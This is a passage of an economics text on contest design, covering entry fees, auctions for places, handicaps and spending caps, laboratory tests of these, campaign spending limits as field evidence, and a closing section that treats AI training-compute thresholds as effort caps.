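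Fixed costs make a tournament with two firms cheaper for the sponsor than one with three. If each firm must also spend 5 on a laboratory before it can start, the sponsor has to lower each fee by 5. Its net cost is then 75 with three firms and 70 with two.

Differences in ability usually strengthen the case for admitting only two firms. Suppose there are no fixed costs and the third firm pays 1.5 per unit of research, while the other two pay 1. To include the third firm, the sponsor can charge an entry fee of only about 2.1, which leaves the lower-cost firms with large profits. Including it raises the sponsor's net cost from 60 to about 99.

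Fullerton and McAfee prove that the sponsor pays least with two firms if the firms' costs meet a certain condition. Roughly, each additional firm must be at least as far above the average cost of its group as the previous one was. The condition fails if one firm has much lower costs than several similar rivals. With unit costs of 1, 4 and 4, the sponsor pays 276 with two firms and 260 with three, because the second high-cost firm puts more pressure on the low-cost firm.

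Two more recent papers study all-pay contests in which the organiser can admit the most able applicants without charging them, and contestants know only their own ability. They reach opposite conclusions. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) finds that contestants try hardest when the organiser admits everyone. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that individual effort is highest when the organiser admits only two. It also finds that, to maximise total effort in a very large field, the organiser should never admit more than about 32% of applicants.

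A small example supports Liu and colleagues' result. Suppose three applicants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prize is worth 1, and the cost of effort is effort divided by ability. An applicant with an ability of 1 makes an effort of 0.67 if all three compete and 0.77 if only the best two do. Sun and colleagues get a different result because they assume that a contestant learns nothing about the other applicants' abilities from being admitted. In fact, admission is evidence that the other applicants are weaker, since somebody had to rank below the cutoff.

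### Auctioning the places

A sponsor that wants only two firms may not know which two to choose. It could auction the places, but Fullerton and McAfee show that ordinary auctions can fail to pick the ablest firms because the value of a place depends on who else gets one.

Suppose three firms apply for two places in a tournament with a prize of 90. Each firm knows only its own research cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. The two highest bidders get the places, and both pay the third-highest bid. A firm should bid what a place would be worth to it if it only just got in, because only then would a slightly different bid change the result.

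A firm that only just gets in faces a rival with a lower cost than its own. An able firm would therefore face an even abler rival, while a weak firm may face one that is only a little better. In this example, the disadvantage of facing a stronger rival exactly cancels the advantage of having a lower cost. Every firm values a place at about 10.2, whatever its cost, so all three bid the same and the sponsor learns nothing about their costs from the bids.

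The auction works for some other ranges of costs. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 4, bids range from 22.5 for the most capable firm possible to about 13 for the least capable. But the sponsor would have to know the range in advance to be sure the auction would work.

Ordinary auctions do even worse when some firms already have a promising invention. If nobody could do further research, the weakest entrant would be certain to lose. A firm that bids what a place would be worth to the weakest entrant would therefore bid nothing. But if every firm bid nothing, a small bid would secure a place, so this isn't an equilibrium. Fullerton and McAfee prove that the auction can't reliably select the best firms when some already have a promising invention, even if research continues after entry.

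They propose an auction in which every applicant pays its bid, even if it doesn't get a place. Each firm weighs a higher bid against a better chance of getting in. Against the same rivals, a place is worth more to an abler firm, so abler firms always bid more. In the example with costs starting at zero, the ablest possible firm bids 10.2, a firm in the middle of the range bids 7.7 and the weakest possible firm bids nothing. The three applicants' bids add up to about 20.5 on average, the same as two firms paying 10.2 each.

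The sponsor can also pay each entrant a sum for entry. Fullerton and McAfee show that this doesn't change the sponsor's expected cost, because the firms raise their bids by the same total amount.

An all-pay entry auction is itself a contest, but the bids are paid to the sponsor and needn't use up resources. *Innovation contests with entry auction* (Giebe, 2014) also uses an auction to select innovators whose ability the buyer can't see.

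### Handicapping the best firm

Sometimes a buyer can't charge suppliers anything before they start work, which rules out both entry fees and selling places by auction. Che and Gale study this case in *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003). They find that, in a large class of contests, the buyer does best by inviting two suppliers, who each develop an innovation and then name the prize they want for it. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap that supplier.

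In a simple all-pay auction between the usual pair, with values of 8 and 2, a handicap on the strong side raises total effort. If the judge counts only a quarter of the strong side's effort, that side must spend 4 to match an effort of 1, which makes the contest even. The strong side then spends 4 on average and the weak side 1, so total effort rises from 1.25 to 5. A regulator who wants less spending should avoid such handicaps, though they may suit a buyer who wants a better invention.

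### Fees in the laboratory

Duffy and colleagues tested entry fees on 120 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students competed in pairs or groups of three in lottery contests for a prize of 100 points, under six different fees. They decided whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing how many others had entered. The table shows the results for groups of three, with total effort calculated from the entry rates and average bids.

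| Entry fee | Share who entered | Entrants' average bid | Total effort | Predicted total effort | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 42 | 102 | 67 | 102 |
| 11 | 81% | 44 | 107 | 67 | 133 |
| 25 | 71% | 42 | 90 | 45 | 143 |
| 40 | 69% | 39 | 81 | 27 | 165 |
| 70 | 44% | 36 | 48 | 6 | 141 |
| 110 | 18% | 43 | 23 | 0 | 83 |

Larger fees reduced total effort, mostly by keeping people out. Those who entered bid almost as much as before, and at every fee they bid far more than the theory predicts. With a fee of 40, the groups paid an average of 165 points for a prize worth 100, although in theory the average payment should never exceed the value of the prize.

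A firm with money at stake might learn to avoid such losses, and these students faced each fee only once. Students who did better on a short reasoning test overbid less. Still, the experiment suggests that a moderate fee can make a contest much more expensive for entrants while reducing effort only a little.

Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model without entry fees. At the University of New Mexico, 103 students paid for random draws between 0 and 999, and the highest draw in each group won. Most students followed a stopping rule, as Taylor predicted, although their thresholds varied widely. In all but one version of the experiment, they made slightly fewer draws than predicted.

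The exception had many competitors and a long deadline. Keen students had time to make more extra draws than cautious students skipped, so total spending was excessive. This gives a sponsor another reason to keep the field small or shorten the tournament.

### Crowded contests outside the laboratory

Studies of real contests support Taylor's claim about effort but cast doubt on the advice to admit only two firms. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. Groups of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time, so the researchers could compare them.

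Contestants did worse on average when they had more rivals, but a larger group was more likely to include someone with an exceptionally good solution. For problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where nobody could tell in advance which approach would work, extra competitors improved the best result. For more routine problems, the loss of effort mattered more.

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment and found that most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled did better. Removing weak competitors could therefore lower the effort of the most skilled. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) found that more competition in logo design contests led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting old ones, but heavy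 competition led them to stop investing altogether.

These three studies compare levels of competition, not fees, so they show what effects a smaller field might have but not which firms a fee would keep out.

### A fee compared with a cap

An entry fee reduces total effort by keeping some firms out, while a cap limits the effort of each firm that competes. Suppose three equal firms compete for a prize of 90, and a regulator wants to cut their total effort from 60 to 45. A fee of 22.5 does this by removing one firm, but it leaves the other two with no expected gain. A cap of 15 on each firm's effort also cuts the total to 45, but all three firms stay in and each expects to gain 15.

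Those gains attract new competitors. If two more firms join, each of the five wants to spend only 14.4, so the cap no longer binds and total effort is 72, more than before the regulator acted. A cap therefore works best where entry is already difficult, or together with an entry fee. With the cap of 15 and a fee of 10, a fourth firm would stay out, total effort would be 45, and each of the three firms would keep 5. A uniform tax on effort leaves expected gains unchanged, so it would not affect entry.

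A fee can also entrench the leader, and a licence sold at a flat price is such a fee. In the lottery contest with values of 8 and 2, a licence priced at 0.10 can keep the weak side out. Total effort would then fall from 1.6 to almost nothing, and the strong side's expected gain would rise from 5.12 to about 7.90 after paying for the licence. A leading firm may therefore have good reason to support an expensive licence.

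## Laboratory tests of caps

Che and Gale's model predicts that when one of two rivals is known to value a prize more, a spending cap just below half of what the prize is worth to the other rival will raise their total spending. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) tested this in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* with 240 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. They assigned the prize values, set the cap and paid participants according to how they did.

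The participants competed in pairs in an all-pay auction. The prize was worth 180 Talers (3 euros) to the strong player and 60 Talers (1 euro) to the weak player, and both knew this. Each person played 40 rounds, 20 in each role, against changing, anonymous opponents and earned money from four rounds drawn at random.

The contest had five versions, with 48 people in each. One had a limit of 200, far more than anyone should want to spend. Another had a strict cap of 29, just under half of 60. The other three had a mild cap of 53 and differed only in who won ties. The table covers the second half of the rounds in each role, when people had some experience. The last column is calculated from average payoffs.

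| Cap and tie-breaking rule | Strong side's effort, predicted | Observed | Weak side's effort, predicted | Observed | Total effort, predicted | Observed | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding cap, coin toss | 30.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 45.7 | 78% |
| 29, coin toss | 29.0 | 25.2 | 29.0 | 20.2 | 58.0 | 45.4 | 65% |
| 53, coin toss | 30.0 | 35.2 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 52.8 | 75% |
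| 53, strong side wins one tie in six | 33.3 | 25.7 | 47.0 | 26.1 | 80.3 | 51.9 | 46% |
| 53, weak side wins every tie | 23.4 | 27.0 | 45.2 | 31.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 | 33% |

### The strict cap

The strict cap raised the weak side's average effort by 63%, but the strong side cut its effort by about the same amount. Total effort therefore hardly changed, whereas theory had predicted a 45% rise.

Under this cap, theory predicts that both sides will spend 29 every time. Across all rounds, the strong side did so 84% of the time. The weak side did so 68% of the time and spent nothing 22% of the time. Nobody could spend more than 29, so every departure from the prediction lowered total spending. Without a cap, people spent somewhat more than predicted, as is common in all-pay experiments, and this further narrowed the gap between capped and uncapped spending.

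The weak side also had very little to gain by following the theory. If the strong side always spends 29 Talers, a weak player who spends the same has an even chance of winning 60, for an expected gain of 1 Taler, or less than two cents. Against the strong players' actual choices, spending 29 gained 6.2 Talers on average, which is still not much for the risk. People who described themselves as unwilling to take risks tended to avoid spending the full 29.

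The researchers set the cap where the predicted total is highest, which is also where the weak side gains least by matching. A cap of 24 would have given the weak side an expected gain of 6, but if both sides spent 24, the total would be only 48, barely above the 45.7 that people spent with no cap. So when a coin toss breaks ties, there may be no cap for this pair that both raises spending much and gives the weak side a solid reason to compete.

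Under the strict cap, the side that valued the prize more won 65% of the time instead of 78%, a smaller drop than the theory predicts. The two sides' combined gain fell from about 108 Talers to 92.

None of the caps was low enough to test whether a cap can cut spending, but an experiment is hardly needed to show that it can. If two people are each capped at 15, they cannot spend more than 30 in total.

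### Mild caps and ties

When ties are broken by a coin toss, a cap of 53 should in theory leave average effort unchanged. In the experiment, total effort was 16% higher with the cap than without it, but effort varied so much between groups that the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the later rounds, only the cap that let the weak side win every tie clearly raised total effort, by 27%, from 45.7 to 58.2. The study's conclusion describes the differences between the mild caps and the uncapped contest as statistically insignificant, but its appendix reports a *p*-value of 0.006 for this cap, meaning that so large a difference would rarely arise by chance. The result still calls for some caution because each version had only six independent groups and the appendix compares total effort across ten pairs of versions.

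*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2016), an earlier version of the study, counted all 40 rounds and found that all three mild caps raised total effort significantly, by 22% to 27%. The two sets of averages imply that the mild cap with coin-toss ties raised total effort by about 36% in the first ten rounds of each role and by 16% in the last ten, so part of the effect may have come from inexperience. It isn't clear which rounds are the better guide to policy, since a firm may enter a large contest only once but will think harder about it than a student does about one round.

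Szech recommends combining a mild cap with a tie-breaking rule that favours the weak side. When the strong side values the prize at 180 and the weak side at 60, her formula gives a cap of 45, with the strong side winning a quarter of ties and total effort reaching 90. The nearest test used a cap of 53 and gave the strong side a one-in-six chance of winning a tie, a probability familiar from dice. The predicted total effort was 80.3, but participants spent only 51.9.

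The strong side was expected to spend more than under a coin toss, because the weak side had become a more serious rival. Instead it often spent nothing, even though almost any small effort would have done better on average. Fear of losses can't explain this, because both sides often spent nothing, which made even a tiny effort a good bet.

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. In their account, a naive player picks an effort at random, and a rival who expects this spends the cap of 53. A strong player who looks one step further expects a rival at the cap, sees that a one-in-six chance of 180 is worth only 30, and spends nothing. This would explain why efforts piled up at zero and at the cap. But the researchers fitted the explanation after seeing the data and tried three descriptions of the naive player, so it is only suggestive.

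### Limited budgets and coarse steps

Earlier experiments limited spending by giving people fixed budgets, but did not evaluate the limit as a policy. Rapoport and Amaldoss (2000), in *Mixed strategies and iterative elimination of strongly dominated strategies*, studied a two-person all-pay contest for a fixed reward, in which both players lost if they tied. In some pairs the players had equal budgets, and in others one had more.

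When budgets are unequal, players can rule out many choices by reasoning alone. Suppose the reward is 10, and one player can invest up to 5 and the other up to 4, in whole units. The richer player can guarantee a gain of 5 by investing 5, so it should never invest 0. The poorer player then can't win by investing 1. With that choice ruled out, the richer player has no reason to invest 2, which wins no more often than 1. Continuing this way leaves the richer player with 1, 3 and 5, and the poorer one with 0, 2 and 4. Rapoport and Amaldoss found evidence that people take only a limited number of such steps. The equilibrium matched average behaviour but not individual behaviour.

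*Mixed-strategy play in single-stage first-price all-pay auctions with symmetric players* (Rapoport and Amaldoss, 2004) varied group size and prize value, and again found that the theory described average behavior but not individual behavior. Gradual learning by individuals accounted for the main trends in spending.

Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy (2003), in *Caps on Bidding in All-Pay Auctions*, pointed out that the 2000 analysis had missed some equilibria of the game with equal budgets, and argued that this matters for interpreting the data. The example above shows why if both players can invest up to 5. In one equilibrium, each player invests 5 half the time and each smaller amount a tenth of the time. Together they invest 7 on average, and neither expects a gain. In another, one player uses only 1, 3 and 5 and the other only 0, 2 and 4, as if their budgets were unequal. Together they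 then invest 5 on average, and one of them expects to gain 5.

An experimenter who found an average total of 5 might conclude that people had spent less than the theory predicts, when they were following a different equilibrium. Pooling the two players' data could hide this, because together they use every amount from 0 to 5, and only the frequencies of 0 and 5 would look different.

Rapoport and Amaldoss replied (*In search of experimental support for an asymmetric equilibria solution*, 2007) that their data "soundly reject" these alternating patterns, on average and for individuals. That seems plausible, since two players would somehow have to settle who takes the better role. The warning about coarse steps still applies to other experiments, and is one reason the Bonn study let people bid in tenths of a Taler.

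### A limit that protects the incumbent

Opponents of campaign spending limits argue that the limits protect incumbents, because challengers need money to overcome the advantages incumbents start with. *Contests with Incumbency Advantages* (Otsubo 2012) tested a simple version of this argument on 256 students in Jena, Germany. An incumbent and a challenger who valued the prize equally spent tokens in an all-pay auction. The incumbent's only advantage was winning ties.

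That is enough for a limit to favour the incumbent, which can guarantee victory by spending the full limit. If the prize is worth 15, a guaranteed win leaves the incumbent with 2 when the limit is 13 and 7 when it is 8. A tighter limit should therefore reduce spending on both sides and make the challenger less likely to win.

Each student kept one role for 60 rounds, and Otsubo analysed the last 30.

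| Limit | Prize | Total effort, predicted | Observed | Challenger's effort, predicted | Observed | Challenger won, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 29% |
| 8 | 15 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 16% | 13% |
| 13 | 20 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 23% | 19% |
| 8 | 20 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9% | 11% |

The tighter limit cut total effort by 24% with the smaller prize and 30% with the larger one, compared with a predicted 38% for both. It also cut the challenger's chance of winning by more than half with the smaller prize and by about two fifths with the larger one.

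The biggest surprise was that challengers stayed out more often than predicted. With a limit of 13 and a prize of 15, they spent nothing 38% of the time instead of 20%, and all eight groups showed the same tendency. They lost little by staying out, because in theory a challenger only breaks even by competing. Incumbents benefited and won more often than predicted. As in the budget experiments, the averages hid large differences between people. For about 70% of the students, the proportions in which they chose different amounts had a statistically significant difference from the equilibrium.

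Every version of Otsubo's experiment had a limit, so it tests tightening a limit rather than introducing one. It also left out other differences between candidates, such as how easily they raise money, that could make a limit help the challenger instead.

The results from Bonn and Jena are more encouraging than the theory for a regulator who wants less spending. Tighter limits reduced spending in Jena, as the model predicted. In Bonn, the strict cap did not produce the increase that Che and Gale's model predicts. Spending clearly increased only under a rule that gave every tie to the weak side.

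### From the laboratory to real contests

There seems to be no laboratory test of a uniform tax on effort, or of a cap imposed as a policy in a lottery contest. Some lottery experiments have varied people's budgets, but a smaller budget isn't quite the same as a cap, because it makes people poorer as well as limiting what they can spend.

Such a test would be worth running because people overspend heavily in lottery contests, as they did in the entry-fee experiment by Duffy and colleagues. In their groups of three with no fee, a cap of 30 points would not change spending in theory, but it would have limited many of the students. Caps in lotteries may therefore reduce spending by more than the models predict. The effect of a tax is harder to predict because it depends on whether people who overspend still take the price into account.

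The existing experiments isolate the mechanism well. Participants in Bonn knew both values, the computer rejected any bid above the cap, and bidding was the only way to compete. Under those conditions, stopping the strong side from outbidding the weak side made the weak side try harder. If total spending does not rise even in the laboratory, a large rise seems less likely in a real contest, where rivals are unsure of each other's values.

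Those same conditions leave out most of what makes real caps hard to enforce. The students could not hide spending, switch to an uncapped input as the navies did after 1922, or exceed the cap and pay a fine. Even if the cap made competing more profitable, no third rival could join. Each round was also separate from the others, whereas a company may spend years building laboratories before it knows whether it has won.

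The stakes were also small, with average earnings of €17.58. A student may not bother to work out that matching the strict cap brings an expected gain of 1 Taler. If the prize were worth $6 billion to the weaker of two firms, the same calculation would give an expected gain of $100 million from spending $2.9 billion. A firm would certainly notice the $100 million, but it might be more afraid of losing the $2.9 billion. Experiments with students cannot show which would matter more.

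## Campaign spending limits as field evidence

Elections offer the best test of caps outside the laboratory. A race usually has only a few serious candidates, and one is often much stronger than the others. About half of the world's democracies limit what each candidate may spend, and candidates usually have to report their spending. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2016) describes the British law of 1883 that many countries copied. It gave candidates 28 days after an election to file accounts with receipts. Candidates who filed false accounts risked fines, prison or a ban from standing again.

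A spending limit caps what a candidate spends on the campaign, whereas a contribution limit caps only what one donor may give, so a candidate who finds more donors can still spend more. The United States has contribution limits, but its Supreme Court struck down mandatory spending limits in 1976. Most of the useful evidence on spending limits therefore comes from other countries.

### What an incumbent changes in the theory

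American judges have disagreed about whether spending limits would help incumbents or challengers. In a 2003 case, Justice Scalia argued that equal limits favour incumbents, because voters already know them. Justice Stevens answered that incumbents also find it easier to raise money, and that a limit would make this advantage less useful.

Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, model both advantages in one all-pay auction. They add a third difference, that a challenger's money may win more votes than the same amount spent by an incumbent.

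Suppose the incumbent would spend up to 8 to win for certain, while the challenger, who finds it harder to raise money, would spend up to 2. Voters lean towards the incumbent, a head start worth 0.5 units of spending. If both sides' money is equally effective, a cap of 1 raises the incumbent's chance of winning from 88% to 98% and cuts total spending from 0.80 to 0.36. As in the earlier case of a politician who prefers one lobbyist, the cap restricts only the side without the head start. Pastine and Pastine prove that, when both sides' money is equally effective, a cap always helps an incumbent who starts ahead, however small the head start and whoever is better at raising money.

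The results change if the challenger's money counts double. The table shows results for the same two candidates, calculated with the formulas in *Political Campaign Spending Limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2010), an earlier version of the paper.

| Cap | Incumbent's average spending | Challenger's average spending | Total | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 25% |
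| 3 | 1.13 | 1.47 | 2.59 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1% |

Without a cap, the incumbent can always win by spending slightly more than 3.5, and the challenger stays out half the time. A cap of 3 prevents this and lets the challenger guarantee victory by spending just over 1.75, so the challenger always competes and total spending rises by 28%. Any cap between about 2.4 and 3.5 raises the total. Once the cap falls below 0.5, doubling the challenger's money no longer makes up for the head start, and the incumbent is almost sure to win.

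Pastine and Pastine themselves doubt some of these numbers. A challenger's money may work better only because voters have not heard of the challenger yet. In that case, this advantage should fade as the campaign goes on, and the challenger should at best catch up. The prediction is more plausible if making a first impression is easier than changing an old one.

The sudden reversals also come from the all-pay rule. Suppose instead that the election is a simple lottery, both sides' money is equally effective, and the head start counts as 0.5 units of free effort. Without a cap, the incumbent spends 0.78, the challenger spends 0.32, and the incumbent wins 80% of the time. With a cap of 0.43, both spend up to the cap and the incumbent's chance of winning falls to 68%. With a cap of 0.1, that chance rises to 86%, because neither side can spend enough to outweigh the head start. Total spending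 falls from 1.10 to 0.86 and then to 0.20.

In both models, therefore, a moderate limit can help challengers and a very strict one can protect incumbents. The models differ on whether a limit can raise total spending and on whom a moderate limit helps when money is equally effective for both candidates.

### Britain since 1885

Fouirnaies collected the accounts of more than 58,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2010. A seat's spending limit depended on its number of voters, and large seats differ from small ones in other ways, so simply comparing seats with high and low limits would be misleading.

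Changes in the formula provide a better comparison. Each seat's limit was a base sum plus an amount per voter, with more allowed in "county" seats, where distances made campaigning more expensive. Until 1917, candidates in county seats could spend almost twice as much as those in comparable "borough" seats. Reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 cut the county limits by more than the borough ones. Fouirnaies compares how elections changed in the two kinds of seat, allowing for the number of voters.

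This design would fail if something else changed county elections at the same time as the reforms. Members of parliament who argued for the reforms pointed to better transport and communications in the countryside, which could have affected elections directly. The results hold when Fouirnaies allows county and borough seats to follow separate trends, though that can't rule out a sudden change that coincided with a reform. Liberal, Conservative and Labour politicians introduced one reform each, which makes it less likely that the reforms were a plot to protect one party.

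A £1 lower spending limit reduced total spending in a seat by about 69p and the average candidate's spending by about 43p. Lower limits also attracted more candidates, whose spending offset some of the saving, as new entrants' spending can in a capped research tournament.

Fouirnaies reports the other effects for a change of £100,000 at 2018 prices, which is very large given that the average limit was £38,000. Scaled down to a cut of £10,000, the estimates imply one extra candidate for every 27 seats, and a fall in the incumbent's share of about 1.5 percentage points for votes and 1.3 points for spending.

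Incumbents may do well under loose limits because they were already strong candidates, not because they hold the seat. Fouirnaies also compares the same people before and after they won office. Holding a seat added about 2.5 points to their share of the vote on average, and this advantage was 2 points larger where the limit was £100,000 higher. The main estimate for the same difference in limits is almost 15 points, so most of that effect seems to reflect something other than the benefits of office.

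Fouirnaies also expected looser limits to favour the wealthy, and used titles such as earl or knight as a rough sign of wealth and connections. The share of titled candidates rises with the limit, but in the most careful comparison the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

The published version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), extends the data to 2019 and more than 70,000 candidates. It again finds that higher limits raise spending, reduce the number of candidates and help incumbents. Advertising accounts for most of the extra spending, and higher limits hurt Labour candidates the most.

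Spending on British candidates' campaigns fell from up to 20,000 times the average adult income in a nineteenth-century election to about 500 times recently, according to CEPR, a network of economists. CEPR names the spending limits as a main cause. They can't be the only cause, because the average candidate spent 75% of the limit between 1885 and 1911 but only about a third of it in recent elections.

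### Canada and Brazil

The Canadian and Brazilian studies rely on bends or jumps in the rules that set each district's spending limit. Towns just on either side of a jump are otherwise very similar, so a difference in their elections probably comes from the limit.

Milligan and Rekkas (2008) studied the Canadian federal elections of 1997 and 2000 in *Campaign spending limits, incumbent spending, and election outcomes*. The limits mostly restricted incumbents. Where limits were higher, races were less close, fewer candidates ran and fewer people voted. The turnout result is a little surprising, because one might expect less campaigning to reduce turnout.

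Although the limits made races closer, Pastine and Pastine note that Milligan and Rekkas found no meaningful effect on who won. Pastine and Pastine suggest that limits may help the incumbent in some districts and the challenger in others, so the effects cancel out. A simpler possibility is that most incumbents had leads large enough to survive a closer race.

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, examined a reform that limited spending in Brazil's mayoral elections and found that stricter limits made re-election less likely. The stricter limits also attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. In the short run, they did not noticeably improve policy outcomes such as education and health.

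These results fit the all-pay model poorly. According to Pastine and Pastine, earlier work by David Samuels found that Brazilian incumbents and challengers gained equally from campaign spending. In that case, the all-pay model implies that a limit should have helped any mayor who started ahead. Samuels also found that holding office in Brazil brings little name recognition, so the mayors may have had no head start. The lottery model explains the pattern more easily, because in that model a moderate limit hurts whoever is better at raising money, even if that candidate also starts ahead.

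### France, where reimbursement mattered more

French local elections let researchers study spending limits separately from the public money that often accompanies them. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022, revised January 2025) examines elections to the councils that run France's departments. A 1990 law capped spending in districts with at least 9,000 inhabitants. Since 1995, the state has also reimbursed candidates in those districts for the personal money they spend, up to half of the cap, if they win more than 5% of the vote. Smaller districts have neither the cap nor the reimbursement.

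The main sample covers 9,938 races between 1998 and 2011, when both rules applied. About 68% of incumbents in districts just below the threshold won again, and the share was 14.5 percentage points lower just above it. Incumbents above the threshold ran for re-election less often, and those who did run received fewer votes. The previous runner-up became more likely to run and to win, but the total number of candidates hardly changed.

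Those figures alone do not show that the cap was responsible. Broberg and colleagues found no clear effect on incumbents in 1992 and 1994, when the cap applied without reimbursement. They attribute the difference to the reimbursement and conclude that the cap was too loose to matter, because few candidates spent close to it.

The second part of that conclusion depends on the type of contest. In an all-pay contest, a cap can matter even if few people spend the maximum, as with the donation records discussed earlier. Canada may be an example. Milligan and Rekkas found the limit there to be binding mostly for incumbents, yet two thirds of incumbents spent less than 90% of it. In a lottery, any candidate whom the cap restricts spends up to it, so finding few candidates at the cap is good evidence that it is loose. The reading by Broberg and colleagues is therefore reasonable if French elections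 resemble lotteries.

The 1995 reform also applied to municipal elections, but it had no significant effect on their results. Candidates in these elections run on lists and can share their costs. Those at the top of a list are also better known and spend more, so extra money probably wins them fewer votes.

### Has a limit ever raised total spending?

The closest thing to an example is France after 1995. The reform cut the caps to 70% of their previous level and banned corporate donations, yet candidates' spending rose substantially. Many candidates spent almost exactly half of the cap, the largest amount the state would repay, and most of the increase came from their own money. These details suggest that spending rose because the reimbursement made campaigning cheaper, much like the effort subsidies discussed earlier, and probably not because of the tighter cap.

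Spending limits were associated with lower spending in Canada and the United States. Besides the British estimate, Pastine and Pastine cite a study by Palda and Palda of 95 Ontario districts in the 1979 Canadian election, in which a $1 lower limit was associated with 58 cents less spending per candidate. They also cite work on American elections for governor between 1978 and 1997, in which both incumbents and challengers spent less in states that offered public money to candidates who accepted a limit. The American evidence is weaker because the limits were voluntary and, as Broberg and colleagues point out, candidates who choose public funding may differ from those who don't.

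These studies make a large general increase in spending unlikely, but an average can hide a rise in particular races, as it did among the pairs of lobbyists in Matejka and colleagues' model. A better test of Che and Gale's prediction would be to look separately at lopsided districts where the limit is somewhat below what the favourite would otherwise spend.

There is also little evidence on what happens when a limit is first introduced. In the Pastines' example, spending jumps when a cap first binds the incumbent, and further tightening then mostly lowers spending. Fouirnaies's data begin two years after the 1883 law, so they show the effects of changing an existing limit. In France, candidates in districts without a cap do not have to report their spending, which leaves no uncapped group for comparison. British candidates spent far more in 1880 than they have since, which counts against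 a large and lasting jump. But the 1883 law also outlawed various forms of bribery, and that alone may have reduced spending considerably.

### Money outside the limit

All these figures cover only the spending that candidates report. In Avis and colleagues' model, as Fouirnaies describes it, candidates can spend formally or informally. The law caps only formal spending, but informal spending wins fewer votes for the same money. The two add together, as in the earlier case of perfect substitutes, so a candidate who reaches the cap may switch to informal spending. Fouirnaies acknowledges that nobody can observe the total. If some of the money went to informal spending, the real saving was less than the 69p saved on formal campaigns for each £1 cut in the limit.

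Pastine and Pastine point out that incumbents may be able to send free mail, travel to their districts every week and publish reports on their work, all on the expense account of their office. None of this counts as campaign spending, so an equal limit may in effect let the incumbent spend more. Still, tighter limits hurt incumbents in Britain and Brazil, where these privileges evidently did not make up for the lost campaign money.

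Spending can also shift to parties and outside groups. Britain limited candidates' spending from 1883 but did not limit the national parties' campaign spending until a law of 2000. A party that moved money from local meetings to national advertising would have lowered the spending recorded in Fouirnaies's data without reducing its total. In the United States, groups that act independently of a candidate may spend without limit. Measuring this substitution would require comparing outside spending in similar districts with different limits. That is hard to do with British county and borough seats, because a national campaign reaches both.

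Contribution limits leave even more room for substitution. When France banned corporate donations in 1995, candidates put in more of their own money, knowing that the state would repay some of it. A contribution limit may still be worthwhile as a way to weaken a donor's influence over the winner. Broberg and colleagues cite research by Gulzar and co-authors in which looser limits on individual contributions led to more public contracts for the winner's donors. That is evidence about favours, but it provides little information about whether campaigns became more expensive.

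### What carries over to other contests

The finding that tighter limits bring in more candidates probably generalizes best, since it held in Britain, Canada and Brazil, three countries with quite different politics. Tighter limits should also bring more entrants to other contests that newcomers can join easily, but less so where entry takes years of preparation or a lot of money.

The effect on total spending is harder to generalize to other contests, because voters make elections resemble a lottery more than an all-pay auction. Pastine and Pastine cite Steven Levitt's study of 633 races for the US House of Representatives, whose main estimates show no statistically significant effect of either side's spending on the result. The Canadian study did find that spending won votes, according to *Campaign spending affects electoral outcomes* (2009), but a larger share of the vote does not always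 win the seat. The field evidence therefore mostly confirms a case in which theory gave little reason to worry, and we can infer much less from it about contests that the biggest spender nearly always wins.

Enforcement is also easier in elections than in many other contests, because campaigns take place in public and end on a known date. Under the 1883 law, the British government checked each candidate's receipts and let every member of parliament inspect the accounts, so parties could look for cheating by their opponents. Even so, a determined campaign can far exceed a limit, as did the Israeli party that was fined millions of dollars after the 1999 election. If tighter limits lead candidates to hide more of their spending, studies based on official accounts will overstate the savings. The error would probably be larger among companies or armed forces, which have more ways to keep their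 spending secret and no general duty to show one another their receipts.

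## Limits on AI training compute as effort caps

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few suppliers. A regulator could therefore measure the computing power used to train a model more easily than the money spent on a campaign. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training.

### Thresholds, ceilings and shares

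The European Union and California have set compute thresholds, but neither forbids any training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

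In contest terms, these duties are a small entry fee for the top tier. They cost about the same however far a lab goes past the threshold, so they give a lab already above it little reason to train less. They most affect a small developer just below it.

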